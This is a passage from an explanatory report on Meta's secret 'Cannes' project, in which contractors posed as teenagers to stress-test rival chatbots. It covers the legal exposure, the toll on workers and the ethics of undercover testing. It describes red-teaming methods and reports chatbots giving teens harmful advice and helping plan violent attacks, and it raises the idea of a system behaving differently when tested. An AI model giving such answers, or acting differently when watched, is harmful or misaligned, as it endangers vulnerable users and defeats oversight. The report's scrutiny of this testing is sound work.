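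This helps Meta, since all three companies let members of the public open accounts. The contractors used that access for a purpose the companies would object to. But the court expressly left undecided whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorised, or whether a contract or policy can too. A rival could argue that its terms never authorised an account with an invented owner.

*Sandvig v. Barr*, decided by a federal judge in Washington in March 2020, comes closest to the facts of Cannes. Academic researchers planned to create fictitious profiles on job websites to test whether the sites discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms prohibited such profiles, so the researchers asked the court to rule that the government could not constitutionally prosecute them. Judge John Bates, concerned that every website could otherwise write its own criminal law, decided that breaking a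 consumer website's terms was not a crime under the Act. He therefore dismissed the case as moot.

The reasoning applies to invented teenagers as well as invented job applicants, and it does not depend on the researchers' good motives. But it comes from one trial judge, concerns criminal prosecution, and predates *Van Buren*. A California court hearing a civil claim against Meta could disagree.

In the LinkedIn case, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting data from pages open to everyone was probably not access without authorisation. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) describes hiQ as having won on that issue. But National Law Review's *LinkedIn's Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment* reports that hiQ then agreed to a judgment that it had violated the Act, based partly on its use of fake accounts to reach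 password-protected pages. The parties negotiated those conclusions and no judge made them, so they are not a ruling against companies in Meta's position. Proskauer notes that they have no value as precedent.

hiQ also knew that LinkedIn objected, and its freelancers were hiding from a company that had already caught them. None of the accounts of Cannes mentions a rival telling Meta or Covalen to stop. That matters in the Ninth Circuit, which held in a 2016 case brought by Facebook that a breach of terms alone doesn't violate the Act, but that continuing after the owner has clearly withdrawn permission can. If OpenAI has since written to Meta to forbid further testing, a second Cannes would be much riskier than the first.

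Registering as a child complicates the legal question a little. A minor's account gives less access than an adult's in most respects, so the contractors did not lie to get something valuable that is closed to adults. But in August 2025 Character.AI ran a different model for minors, which adults were not meant to see. A lawyer could argue that this model was a separate, restricted area, but the argument seems strained because anyone could reach it by entering a different year of birth.

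A company that sues under the Act also has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and the loss has to come from technological harm. X failed to show this too, because Breyer would not count its lawyers' fees or the cost of investigating what CCDH had taken from servers that did not belong to X. He said the case differed from an earlier one, in which Facebook's staff had disabled a man's accounts, blocked his access and sent him a formal demand to stop. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI run their own services, so the cost of finding and closing dummy accounts might count toward the $5,000.

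A criminal case is even less likely. In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone had broken a website's terms, and gave fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites as an example. The department can change that policy at any time. In Ireland, a 2017 law makes it an offence to access an information system by infringing a security measure without lawful authority or a reasonable excuse. Typing a false birth date into an open registration form does not appear to infringe a security measure, though defeating an age check might.

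### The fear of creating illegal material

One contractor told WIRED that colleagues feared they might be generating or preserving child sexual abuse material, The Next Web reported. Making or possessing such material is generally a crime.

Two lawyers who specialise in online speech reviewed examples for WIRED and said that the material did not amount to soliciting CSAM or to illegal obscenity. They did not review the whole project, though, and the one spreadsheet that WIRED examined contained at least 239 prompts about sex or romance.

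US federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, which can include a computer-generated image that looks like a real child. A written reply does not meet that definition, although obscenity law can apply to text. No report on Cannes describes a chatbot sending back a sexual image of a child.

If a chatbot had produced child sexual abuse images, the contractor's good intentions might not have been a defence. To convict someone of possession, prosecutors have to prove that the person knew what the material was, but they don't have to prove a bad motive for keeping it. Larry Matthews, an American journalist, said that he had traded such images while researching a story. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld his conviction and refused to recognise a defence for journalism. US law has no general exception for people who test AI products.

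The law offers a narrow defence to someone who possesses fewer than three illegal images and promptly, in good faith, destroys them or reports them to the authorities, without letting anyone else see them in the meantime. The Cannes routine was to record each reply for later review, which conflicts with those conditions. A worker who followed the routine after receiving an illegal image could have lost the defence.

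Irish law would probably matter more for staff in Dublin. Ireland's main statute on the subject, from 1998, appears broad enough to cover some written documents as well as images, so the distinction between text and pictures may offer less protection there. The statute has a defence for possession for "bona fide research", which the accused has to prove. It is uncertain whether secret commercial testing of a competitor would qualify.

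The UK's approach relies instead on permission in advance. In November 2025, the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise particular testers, such as AI developers and child-protection charities, to check whether a model can produce CSAM. Authorised testers who kept to the conditions would not commit an offence if the model did produce it. The scheme depends on ministers making regulations that set out who may test and how.

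The proposal came after the August 2025 round, and nothing in the reporting suggests that Meta or Covalen had such an authorisation. UK law would also not normally apply to work done in Dublin. A defence to a criminal charge would not override a rival's terms of service, so even an authorised tester might need the rival's consent to avoid a breach of contract.

### Regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, already had an inquiry into chatbots and children open while Cannes was under way. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) reports that the inquiry began on September 11, 2025. The FTC's announcement lists seven recipients of its orders: Google's parent company Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The recipients include all three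 companies whose chatbots Meta tested, as well as Meta itself.

The commission asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after launching a product, and how they enforce their age restrictions. Meta's answers are not public, but they might have mentioned the project if Meta used the Cannes results to improve its own chatbot. The FTC conducted the inquiry under its power to carry out broad studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The inquiry is not an accusation against any of the seven companies, though it could lead to a report or inform later cases.

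A separate FTC investigation became public on September 30, 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) and ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) both reported it. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the two reports, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), the agency had opened the investigation that summer, and neither outlet named every company involved or the specific conduct being examined. The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026). Nothing connects the investigation with WIRED's story, which also appeared in the summer.

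American states have put more direct pressure on Meta. Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* reports that nearly every state attorney general asked Congress for stronger online protections for minors two months after Meta reached a $17 billion settlement with a group of states. The settled dispute was not about Cannes either.

The Next Web points to two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, that push companies to address the risks their systems pose to minors. These laws are more relevant to how the chatbots answered than to the contractors' use of fake teen accounts.

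As of early December 2026, no regulator in the US or Europe is known to have opened a case about Cannes itself. This may be partly because the project deceived three large competitors that can hire their own lawyers, rather than the consumers regulators usually protect. None of the three is known to have sued.

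## What the work exposed contractors to

Contractors on Cannes wrote to chatbots as suicidal, abused and ill children, handled pictures of nooses, knives and pills, and read the replies. Some former workers said the material disturbed them, but nobody has published a study of their health. More evidence comes from other Covalen workers, who did similar work on Meta's own AI, and from a small body of research on red teamers. Researchers recommend clear warnings, limits on exposure, counselling and the freedom to stop. Press accounts mention only one protective measure at Covalen, wellness breaks, which workers complained were inconsistent in length.

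### The prompts, images and replies

A message from an invented child in distress only works as a test if it sounds real, so the writer has to imagine what the child fears and how the child would ask for help.

According to 爱范儿, one worker said that everyone they knew on the project was shocked by some of the texts they had to test, and that colleagues wondered whether they would get into trouble. The remark suggests that contractors may not have written every prompt themselves, though they still had to send the prompts under invented children's names.

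Cannibalism appears next to self-harm in the headline of IBTimes UK's *Meta Secretly Paid Workers to Pose as Teenagers to Target Rival AI* (2026). 爱范儿 describes a prompt about a fantasy of eating a neighbour's child. Nothing in the coverage suggests that contractors sent many prompts like this, so cannibalism was probably an oddity rather than a regular subject like self-harm.

Ticong reported that one former worker said, "I've seen a lot of things I wish I hadn't." The worker could have meant the prompts, the images or the replies. 爱范儿 ends its commentary with a rhetorical image of digital labourers retching at their screens, but it quotes no worker describing this.

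If a chatbot's safeguards worked, the contractor would mostly have read refusals and advice to contact a helpline. If they failed, the contractor would have read dangerous advice addressed to a child and then copied it into a spreadsheet. Since the aim was to make the safeguards fail, the contractors who were best at the job probably saw the worst material. Some contractors also feared they might be creating or keeping illegal images of children.

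Hundreds of people shared the work, so the average load may have been moderate. If 300 contractors had split the 45,000 prompts of the August 2025 round equally, each would have sent 150. But the reports don't explain how Covalen divided the subjects, and one person could have spent weeks on prompts about suicide while another worked on jokes about video games.

### Covalen's work on Meta's own AI

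The most detailed testimony from Covalen workers concerns other projects, in which they tested and trained Meta's AI. Several of them spoke in July 2025 to The Journal Investigates, part of the Irish news site The Journal. They wrote prompts for the AI to train it to follow Meta's guidelines. Some had spent entire shifts posing as paedophiles looking for abuse-related information, or as suicidal people.

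One person linked their first self-harm to their work writing prompts about suicide. A single account can't establish the cause, but the claim is much more serious than anything reported from Cannes. Another worker described dreams in which they were sometimes the victim and sometimes, far worse, the perpetrator. Covalen also moderates violent footage for Meta, and that worker may have been a moderator.

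*The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT University in Australia, quotes an AI trainer for Meta who spent "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile". It does not name the trainer's employer, but the description closely matches the Covalen accounts.

A former annotator described the same kind of work in September 2026, in the Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*. She had worked on Meta's AI through Covalen for 14 months, writing prompts and model answers on subjects including suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, sex and child exploitation. She said trainers had to "think like a predator" so that the system could learn what to block.

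These projects were easier to defend than Cannes in that Meta was testing its own product and could fix whatever the workers found. For the workers, though, the work looks much the same, and some of the roles on Meta's AI sound worse, because an annotator might have to play an adult who abuses a child rather than a child in trouble, the usual role in Cannes.

The Journal Investigates published its interviews in July 2025, a month before contractors finished the large Cannes round, and Cannes was still active the following April. Covalen and Meta therefore had public warning for most of the project's known duration that workers found this kind of role-play harmful.

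### How writing prompts differs from moderating content

Red teamers have to create harmful material, or at least send it, and then try to get the chatbot to produce more, whereas content moderators judge material other people have made.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor". They did not survey red teamers themselves. They divided the job into four activities, compared each with an older profession that makes similar demands, and asked how people in that profession protect themselves:

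- **Playing a role** resembles acting. Actors use "de-roling", a routine for leaving a character behind, and talk through the experience with others. A red teamer could use a separate computer profile or chat application for the role and close it at the end of a session.
- **Imagining who might get hurt** resembles therapy, where the supply of new cases never ends. Managers of social workers can reduce exhaustion by giving each person a mix of cases.
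- **Recording the harmful reply** resembles war photography. Some photographers think of disturbing images as radiation, with a dose that adds up, and learn to recognise their own early signs of distress.
- **Doing it all again** resembles content moderation, where limits on exposure and support from colleagues can help.

Pendse and colleagues see moral injury as the main danger of active participation. Moral injury is the guilt or shame people feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest beliefs. They argue that red teamers can suffer it even though the only other party is a machine, and point to an experiment in which volunteers gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual student. The volunteers knew the student was not real but still showed physical signs of stress. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when they communicated with the student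 only by text.

That experiment applies better to someone playing a predator than to most of the work on Cannes, where contractors usually played the victim. Actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees are a closer comparison. Some developed symptoms in daily life similar to those they had acted out. A contractor who writes as a suicidal teenager for weeks might run a similar risk. Contractors could still feel guilty about the other half of the task, which was to hope that the chatbot would give the child a bad answer.

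Writing prompts may be no worse than moderating. Moderators see footage of real people being hurt, often for most of the working day, whereas a Cannes contractor knew the child was invented. The evidence of lasting harm is also much stronger for moderators. At one consultancy, 140 former moderators were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), according to RMIT, and no comparable figure exists for red teamers.

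### What research on red teamers has found

In December 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* described empirical research on red teamers' psychological health as scant. The main study available then was *AURA*, by Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024). In the summer of 2023, they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI, and interviewed 22. They later held workshops with 14 people to check their recommendations.

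Interviewees described moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. One had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talked. Zhang and colleagues also found that the better someone was at making a model produce harmful text, the worse they could feel about themselves.

The survey results are milder. Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Sleep was worse among people who spent more hours a week on harmful content (a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and among those who worked more hours without a break (0.43). These correlations don't prove that the hours caused the worse sleep, but they give employers a reason to limit long sessions without breaks.

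Only nine of the 67 respondents did any red teaming. Those nine typically spent 15 hours a week on harmful content, while most respondents overall spent between 30 and 40. More than three-quarters of respondents were full-time employees, and all 67 had access to professional support such as therapy. Outsourced workers on insecure contracts could easily be doing worse than this sample.

One red teamer in the study found it reassuring to work from a prepared list because they had not come up with the prompts themselves. If Covalen supplied the Cannes prompts ready-made, it may have spared its workers some guilt, though this was evidently not enough for the contractors who spoke of shock.

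Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the effects directly in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to people from prestigious universities in Seoul. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini insult people like them, and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after.

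Participants' distress rose by an average of slightly more than the standard deviation of the changes, which researchers count as a large effect. Participants also felt that others valued their group less than they had thought before, though their individual self-esteem held steady. Five of the 20 had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. These reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

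The experiment had no comparison group and measured distress only immediately afterwards. The researchers offered free counselling for a week, and no participant reported lasting distress. The experiment therefore shows that a short session can upset people, but not what months of sessions would do. Participants averaged about four attempts of six or seven exchanges each, or roughly 27 exchanges in all. By that rough measure, a contractor who sent 150 prompts in the August round did the equivalent of five or six sessions.

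The Korean participants were testing for insults aimed at themselves, which probably made the task more painful. Some Cannes contractors may have been in a similar position. Among hundreds of adults, a few had probably had an eating disorder or been suicidal, and prompts on those subjects would have been personal for them. The Korean researchers also tried to keep out the people most at risk by screening applicants for symptoms of trauma, and they turned seven away with information about counselling.

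Red teaming was a mixed experience for these participants. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more time, and many felt they were protecting others from a biased machine. Pendse and colleagues likewise note that, in an earlier study, Anthropic's red teamers felt positive about their tasks.

A sense of purpose seems to help, and Cannes offered little. The contractors could not expect their work to make ChatGPT or Gemini safer for children, because nobody was telling OpenAI or Google what they had found. They might have hoped it would improve Meta AI, but it is not known whether Meta told them how it used the results.

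### Protective measures

Several groups of researchers treat informed consent as the starting point. Many workers in Zhang and colleagues' study did not understand what the job involved until they were doing it, and wanted earlier warnings about the content and its possible effects. One suggested asking new workers what they were comfortable with and offering them other assignments. *Locating Risk* (2025) examines how the people who design such tasks disclose the dangers, and describes risks to workers' wellbeing as less studied than financial risks.

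A warning helps little if the person can't refuse the work. The clearest examples of a right to refuse are in researchers' rules for their own volunteers. Kim and colleagues let participants stop at any time with full pay, and one person stopped ten minutes early. In *Going PLACES* (2026), students tried to make image generators produce unsafe pictures and could drop out at any point without consequences. The organisers warned them in person beforehand and advised them to split the work into shorter blocks.

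A manager on a project like Cannes could limit contractors' exposure by capping the number of suicide prompts per shift and mixing them with prompts on the project's less disturbing subjects. This would take almost no extra work, because a spreadsheet of prompts already records each prompt's subject, or could easily do so.

The evidence on counselling is more mixed. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of content moderators in which distress was lower where mental health services were available and where people talked to coworkers. Using the services made no significant difference, perhaps because the most distressed people are most likely to seek help, or because the help was poor. Some moderators also feared that counsellors would report back to their employer. Pendse and colleagues therefore recommend confidential support from people independent of the company, along with paid peer supporters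 who have done the job.

Parts of the industry already accept some of these duties, at least on paper:

- OpenAI's account of its outside red teaming calls for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, according to Pendse and colleagues.
- Microsoft's red team tests how chatbots respond to users in distress, including people who express an intention to harm themselves. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team acknowledges that testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material and says it draws on wellbeing research.
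- Appen, which supplies training data for AI, expanded its therapy support for moderators, started a wellness programme and standardised how it asks workers for consent. It did so after working with Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions, which still gave it only 4 points out of 10.
- Scale AI, another supplier of training data, told AFP (2025) that it always warns workers about sensitive subjects, lets them break off a task and offers an anonymous hotline. Workers suing the company say that it exposed them to traumatising content without adequate safeguards, including conversations with a chatbot about suicide and killing.

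The only protective measure reported at Covalen is the wellness break. More than 100 workers had joined a union by July 2025, partly because the length of these breaks was inconsistent and partly because of the toll of the content itself. Covalen may have offered more, since counselling is common in the trade and Meta agreed to provide it for its American moderators in a 2020 legal settlement. But nothing published shows that Cannes contractors received a warning, a choice of subjects or a limit on how many suicide prompts they handled.

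Workers also may not be able to take their scheduled breaks. Moderators at other firms, interviewed for Interaksyon's *Content moderators for Big Tech unite to tackle mental trauma*, described support that existed largely for show and team leaders who asked why someone was away from the computer.

RMIT reported that Meta lets its reviewers blur images and remove their colour, although a recent Australian study has questioned how well this works. Such tools might have helped a little with pictures of nooses and knives, but they don't help someone who has to write a message in the voice of a suicidal child. Protections designed for moderators therefore can't be applied to this work unchanged.

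Workers elsewhere also lack support. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer, and 87% said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The insurance figure has little bearing on Ireland, which has a public health service. The training figure is more relevant, because badly prepared people are less likely to know how to protect themselves.

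A company's internal politics can make things worse. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, some of them outsourced. They found that organisations marginalised vulnerable red teamers. A worker in that position may find it hard to complain, let alone refuse a task.

### Redundancies and bargaining power

Covalen workers had good reason to worry about their jobs during the Cannes project. In November 2025, the company put about 400 roles at risk, and roughly 300 people lost their jobs. Workers went on strike in January 2026 over redundancy pay and union recognition. In April, Covalen put another 720 roles at risk. The Journal reported that managers blamed "business conditions" and said performance was not the reason. No one has reported that Covalen punished a worker for refusing a Cannes prompt, and there is no evidence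 that either round of cuts was related to Cannes.

AI workers at outsourcing firms in Ireland earn around €32,000 a year on average, according to John Bohan, an organiser at the Communications Workers' Union (CWU). Few people on that salary can save enough to quit a job they find disturbing, especially given Irish rents.

Many would also have left without redundancy pay, which Irish law guarantees only after two years with the employer. A committee of Covalen workers said that roughly 400 of those at risk would not qualify, including 58 who would miss out by just a few weeks.

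Under Irish law, those who do qualify receive two weeks' pay for each year of service plus one further week, with weekly pay capped at €600. Someone on the average salary with exactly two years' service would receive about €3,000. Technology companies in Ireland normally pay more than the legal minimum, and The Journal notes that Accenture and Genpact, two other outsourcing firms, had offered enhanced packages. Workers argued that Covalen could afford to do the same because its parent company, CPL, made a €26.1 million profit in 2024.

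The union had limited leverage, partly because a strike loses much of its force when the client already wants less of the work. It had more than 300 members at Covalen, which employs about 2,000 people in Dublin and 2,500 in Limerick, according to Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026). At a meeting in early May, over 100 members voted to strike on May 15 and 22. Eurofound records a one-day strike that month, so the second strike may not have gone ahead.

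The two sides disagreed about when the 30-day consultation over the job cuts had begun. According to the union, Covalen counted from April 27, when staff learned of the cuts on a video call. The workers' committee said the consultation could not have started then, because managers first met the employees' representatives a week later.

Meta requires workers laid off by one of its suppliers to wait six months before they can work on its projects through another. This "cooling-off" period shuts them out of some of the jobs they are best qualified for, since Accenture and other large employers in the same trade also work for Meta. The CWU asked Meta to drop the rule.

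Migrant workers on a general employment permit who lose their jobs have six months to find another, the Irish Examiner reported, and must then apply for a new permit, which costs €1,000 for two years. If the bar on taking another Meta job starts on the same day as that six-month period, it does not lift until the time for finding any job has run out. These workers risk more than their salary by refusing a task or complaining about it. The former annotator who spoke to the paper said that redundancy left migrant workers open to deportation.

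In April, Covalen said that it was following the required consultation process and supporting the affected teams. In May, when it had not yet received notice of a strike, it said that it had "always prioritised direct and open engagement" with employees, respected their right to strike and would keep consulting them. Both statements concern the redundancies. Covalen has not publicly answered questions about how the Cannes prompts affected the people who sent them.

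Meta said it would rely less on outside suppliers as it introduced more advanced AI to enforce its content rules, and that it would approach the change "thoughtfully". Asked about the former annotator's concerns, the company pointed to an article it had published in March, in which it wrote that its AI systems were catching material human reviewers had missed, but that people would always help review the most severe areas, including child safety and suicide. If Meta automates the rest, the remaining reviewers will spend more time on the worst material. *Locating Risk* describes the same shift across the industry, as machines take over routine annotation and leave human workers with trauma-related content and adversarial testing.

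## When posing as a child to test a chatbot is justified

Some of a chatbot's faults appear only when the company believes the user is a child, so a tester has to lie about their age to find them. That justifies the disguise for at least some of the Cannes prompts, but not what Meta did with the answers. Watchdog groups that posed as children in the same period, on a much smaller scale, published their findings, while Meta told neither the public nor the three companies whose chatbots it had tested.

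### Whom the disguise deceives and whom it could harm

No child took part in Cannes. The contractors misled OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, whose records showed a child in distress when the user was an adult doing a job. In most cases, probably nobody at those companies looked at the conversation. A lie that is only stored in a database is a minor wrong, but it becomes more serious when a person has to act on it.

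Similar tests have very probably made human reviewers spend time on children who did not exist. In October 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the nonprofit that X sued over its research, registered four ChatGPT accounts to 13-year-olds and linked each one to a parent account. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the invented crises set off three parental alerts. According to the commentator Brinsa in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a small team of trained reviewers decides whether OpenAI contacts a parent. OpenAI also paused one of the test accounts. No real parent received a false alarm, because CCDH's researchers controlled the parent accounts too.

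Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. A tester's invented crisis could take up their time and delay the response to a real one, but nobody has documented a case.

No such effect is on record for Cannes itself. The August 2025 round can't have set off parental alerts on ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not introduce them until the end of September. After that, the worst plausible outcome was that OpenAI would contact the authorities. It said it would do so in cases of imminent harm if a user under 18 was thinking of suicide and it could not reach the parents, and a contractor's invented child had no parents to reach. None of the reports mentions a police visit or an emergency call.

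It is also only a possibility that the contractors distorted rival companies' safety data. A company that counts how many young users talk about suicide would have included the contractors in its count. They would have had little effect on the figures for ChatGPT as a whole, since OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week had conversations with signs of suicidal planning. They could have had a larger effect on the figures for a small category, such as 13-year-olds writing in French about eating disorders.

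Chats can also become training material. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate took the simple precaution of turning off the setting that lets OpenAI use a customer's conversations to improve its models. Nothing published shows whether the Cannes contractors did the same.

The burden grows with the number of prompts. In a separate 2026 test, Common Sense Media's testers received two parental alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). At that rate, 45,000 prompts sent through parent-linked accounts would produce about 200 alerts. The estimate is very rough, but a project of that size needs a better reason than a small test does.

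Each extra prompt also adds less information as a project grows. With 120 answers, the margin of error on a failure rate of around 40% is about nine percentage points either way. With 1,200 answers it is less than three, and with 15,000 it is below one. Meta had some reason to send more prompts than a watchdog would, because its contractors covered three chatbots, several languages and many subjects. Even so, a few thousand well-chosen prompts would have been enough to answer most questions about whether these products were safe for children.

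### Why a tester may need a child's account

Some companies give minors a different product, as Character.AI did in August 2025 and OpenAI does now. Testers who register truthfully as adults never get access to it.

Posing as a child is most justified when testing parental alerts. OpenAI promises to warn a parent when a teenager may be in danger, and outsiders can check this only by using a teen account linked to a parent's and appearing to be in danger. Putting a real child in that position would be indefensible. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes how testers at Common Sense Media ran this check. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old, discussed self-harm for 15 minutes on a new account without triggering an alert. Longer attempts on other accounts, some lasting an hour, also triggered none. OpenAI could run the same test, but parents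 would then have to trust the company's report of the result.

The case for posing as a child was weaker for ChatGPT in August 2025. Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) wrote in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* that the chatbot did not appear to notice a fake 13-year-old's registered birth date or more obvious signs of the user's age. If it ignored them, a contractor using an adult account would have received much the same answers. A tester could only discover this by opening a child's account, but a few dozen prompts would have been enough.

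Some of the arguments for undercover testing support using an ordinary account rather than a child's. CCDH sent the same 60 prompts to ChatGPT through accounts registered to minors and through the API, which lets software send prompts in bulk. When the researchers used the accounts, ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the prompts. Through the API, it gave at least one harmful answer to only 36, although they tried each prompt 20 times. They suspected that the consumer product had extra settings or hidden instructions that made it more compliant. The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers could also press on after a refusal with the accounts, but it suggests that testing only the underlying model can miss failures that customers would encounter. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) also audited four chatbots as consumer products.

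A tester also has to keep up the role for some time, because Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT did well in short exchanges but that its safety features weakened in extended ones, especially when teenagers built elaborate scenarios. The reports on Cannes don't give the length of the conversations. If most were a single question and answer, the project could have missed the worst failures despite its size.

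Hiding the test from the company needs its own justification, usually that a company may behave differently if it knows about the test in advance. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Nothing suggests that any of the three chatbot companies has done something similar, but a company that knew which accounts belonged to testers could easily watch them more closely.

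A chatbot company could agree in advance to tests from dummy accounts that it can't identify, just as shops hire mystery shoppers without knowing when they will come or what they will look like. This would keep the tests a surprise while removing most of the deception. Meta does not appear to have proposed this to its rivals. They might well have refused to let a competitor test them, but an independent organisation could have run the tests for all of them, including Meta.

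### Undercover testers in housing

American courts have accepted a similar deception in housing for decades. In a paired test, two people of different races, matched in income and other respects, ask the same landlord or estate agent about the same home. Neither intends to move. If the agent tells the white tester about more homes, race is the likely explanation. A single applicant would have had no way of knowing that the agent treated someone else differently.

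Posing as someone else has produced evidence that would be hard to get without deception. For *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, researchers working for the US housing department ran more than 8,000 paired tests. Agents mentioned about 17% fewer homes to Black homebuyers than to equally qualified white buyers.

In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue a company that had falsely told her it had no apartments available. The court held that the Fair Housing Act gave her a right to truthful information even though she had never wanted an apartment and had expected the lie. A year later, in *Richardson v. Howard*, a federal appeals court added that testing also helps honest landlords by quickly clearing them of false accusations.

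Cannes resembles housing tests in an important way, because it is hard to see how a company treats a particular group unless the tester appears to belong to it. But housing testers usually work for civil-rights groups or the government, and their findings go to a court, a regulator or the public. A landlord who sent fake applicants to a competitor's building and kept the results private could hardly use the same justification. Honest companies also don't benefit if nobody sees the results. Gemini may have answered the contractors very well, and Google would have welcomed evidence of that.

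The housing method could also improve chatbot tests. If a tester sends identical prompts from two accounts, one registered at age 13 and one at 30, any consistent difference in the replies shows the effect of the registered age. *Fake Friend* did not include this comparison, and the reports on Cannes don't mention one. Such a comparison would be the best use of a dummy account, because testers have no honest way to make it.

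### What research ethics requires

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows researchers to deceive participants only if the study has significant value and no effective alternative is feasible. They may not deceive people about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

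None of this binds Meta. The code governs psychologists, and US federal rules on human research mostly cover studies that receive federal funding or support applications to drug regulators. Both protect people, but the deceived parties here were companies. An ethics board could easily have decided that Cannes was outside its authority.

A University of Minnesota study suggests that this answer is too convenient. Researchers sent deliberately flawed code to the people who maintain Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether reviewers would catch it. The university's ethics board had concluded that the study did not involve human subjects, but the maintainers, whose time the researchers had used without asking, disagreed. In 2021, a leading maintainer banned contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper. An OpenAI reviewer who reads an invented child's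 messages and must decide whether to call a parent is in a similar position, but the material is more distressing.

Meta's clearest failure under these rules is that it gave no explanation in the ten months between the end of the August 2025 round and WIRED's story. CCDH did better, because OpenAI saw *Fake Friend* the day before publication and had a chance to comment. An ethics board would also have asked about the contractors, whose exposure to disturbing material is an objection to Cannes even if the deception was fair.

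### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests

For *Fake Friend*, CCDH invented three American 13-year-olds: a depressed girl, a girl unhappy with her appearance, and a boy interested in alcohol and drugs. Researchers opened a free ChatGPT account for each child, registered as 13, and worked through 20 prompts per child in conversations of up to two hours. They counted an answer as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. The depressed girl and the boy each received a harmful answer within two minutes, and the girl unhappy with her appearance received one within 20 minutes.

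The study's best-known figure comes from tests through the API, which required no false birth date. CCDH sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers, or 53%, harmful. The fake accounts added evidence about the product a child would use, including that ChatGPT asked for no proof of age or parental consent. They also produced recorded conversations, and the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of them.

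CCDH staff decided what counted as harmful, although a second researcher checked the labels and a third helped settle disagreements. Some prompts were ordinary health questions that a careful chatbot should answer. The researchers also followed up on ChatGPT's suggestions when they thought this might produce something harmful. *Fake Friend* is therefore good evidence that a determined teenager could get dangerous advice quickly, but it does not show how often teenagers do.

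CCDH repeated the exercise after OpenAI released GPT-5, sending 120 prompts to each of two models, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. The older GPT-4o gave 52 harmful answers (43%) and GPT-5 gave 63 (53%). CCDH presented this as a decline in safety, but the difference is too small to show one. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. GPT-4o had also given harmful answers 53% of the time in the original study, so its results varied between studies by as much as the two models differed in the rerun. A much clearer change is that GPT-5 invited the user to continue in 99% of its answers, against 9% for GPT-4o. Quinn does not mention any accounts registered to minors in the rerun.

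*Killer Apps*, which CCDH published with CNN in March 2026, moved from self-harm to violence. Researchers posed as teenage boys planning school shootings, bombings and assassinations. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the ten chatbots tested, including Meta AI and all three that Meta had tested. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Meta AI helped in 97% of its responses. Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses, compared with an average of 12% across all ten, the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reported.

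Desmarais (2026) reports that the test design covered nine chatbots and nine scenarios, while Engadget reports ten chatbots and 18 scenarios. The testers worked in both the US and Ireland, so Engadget may have counted each scenario once per country.

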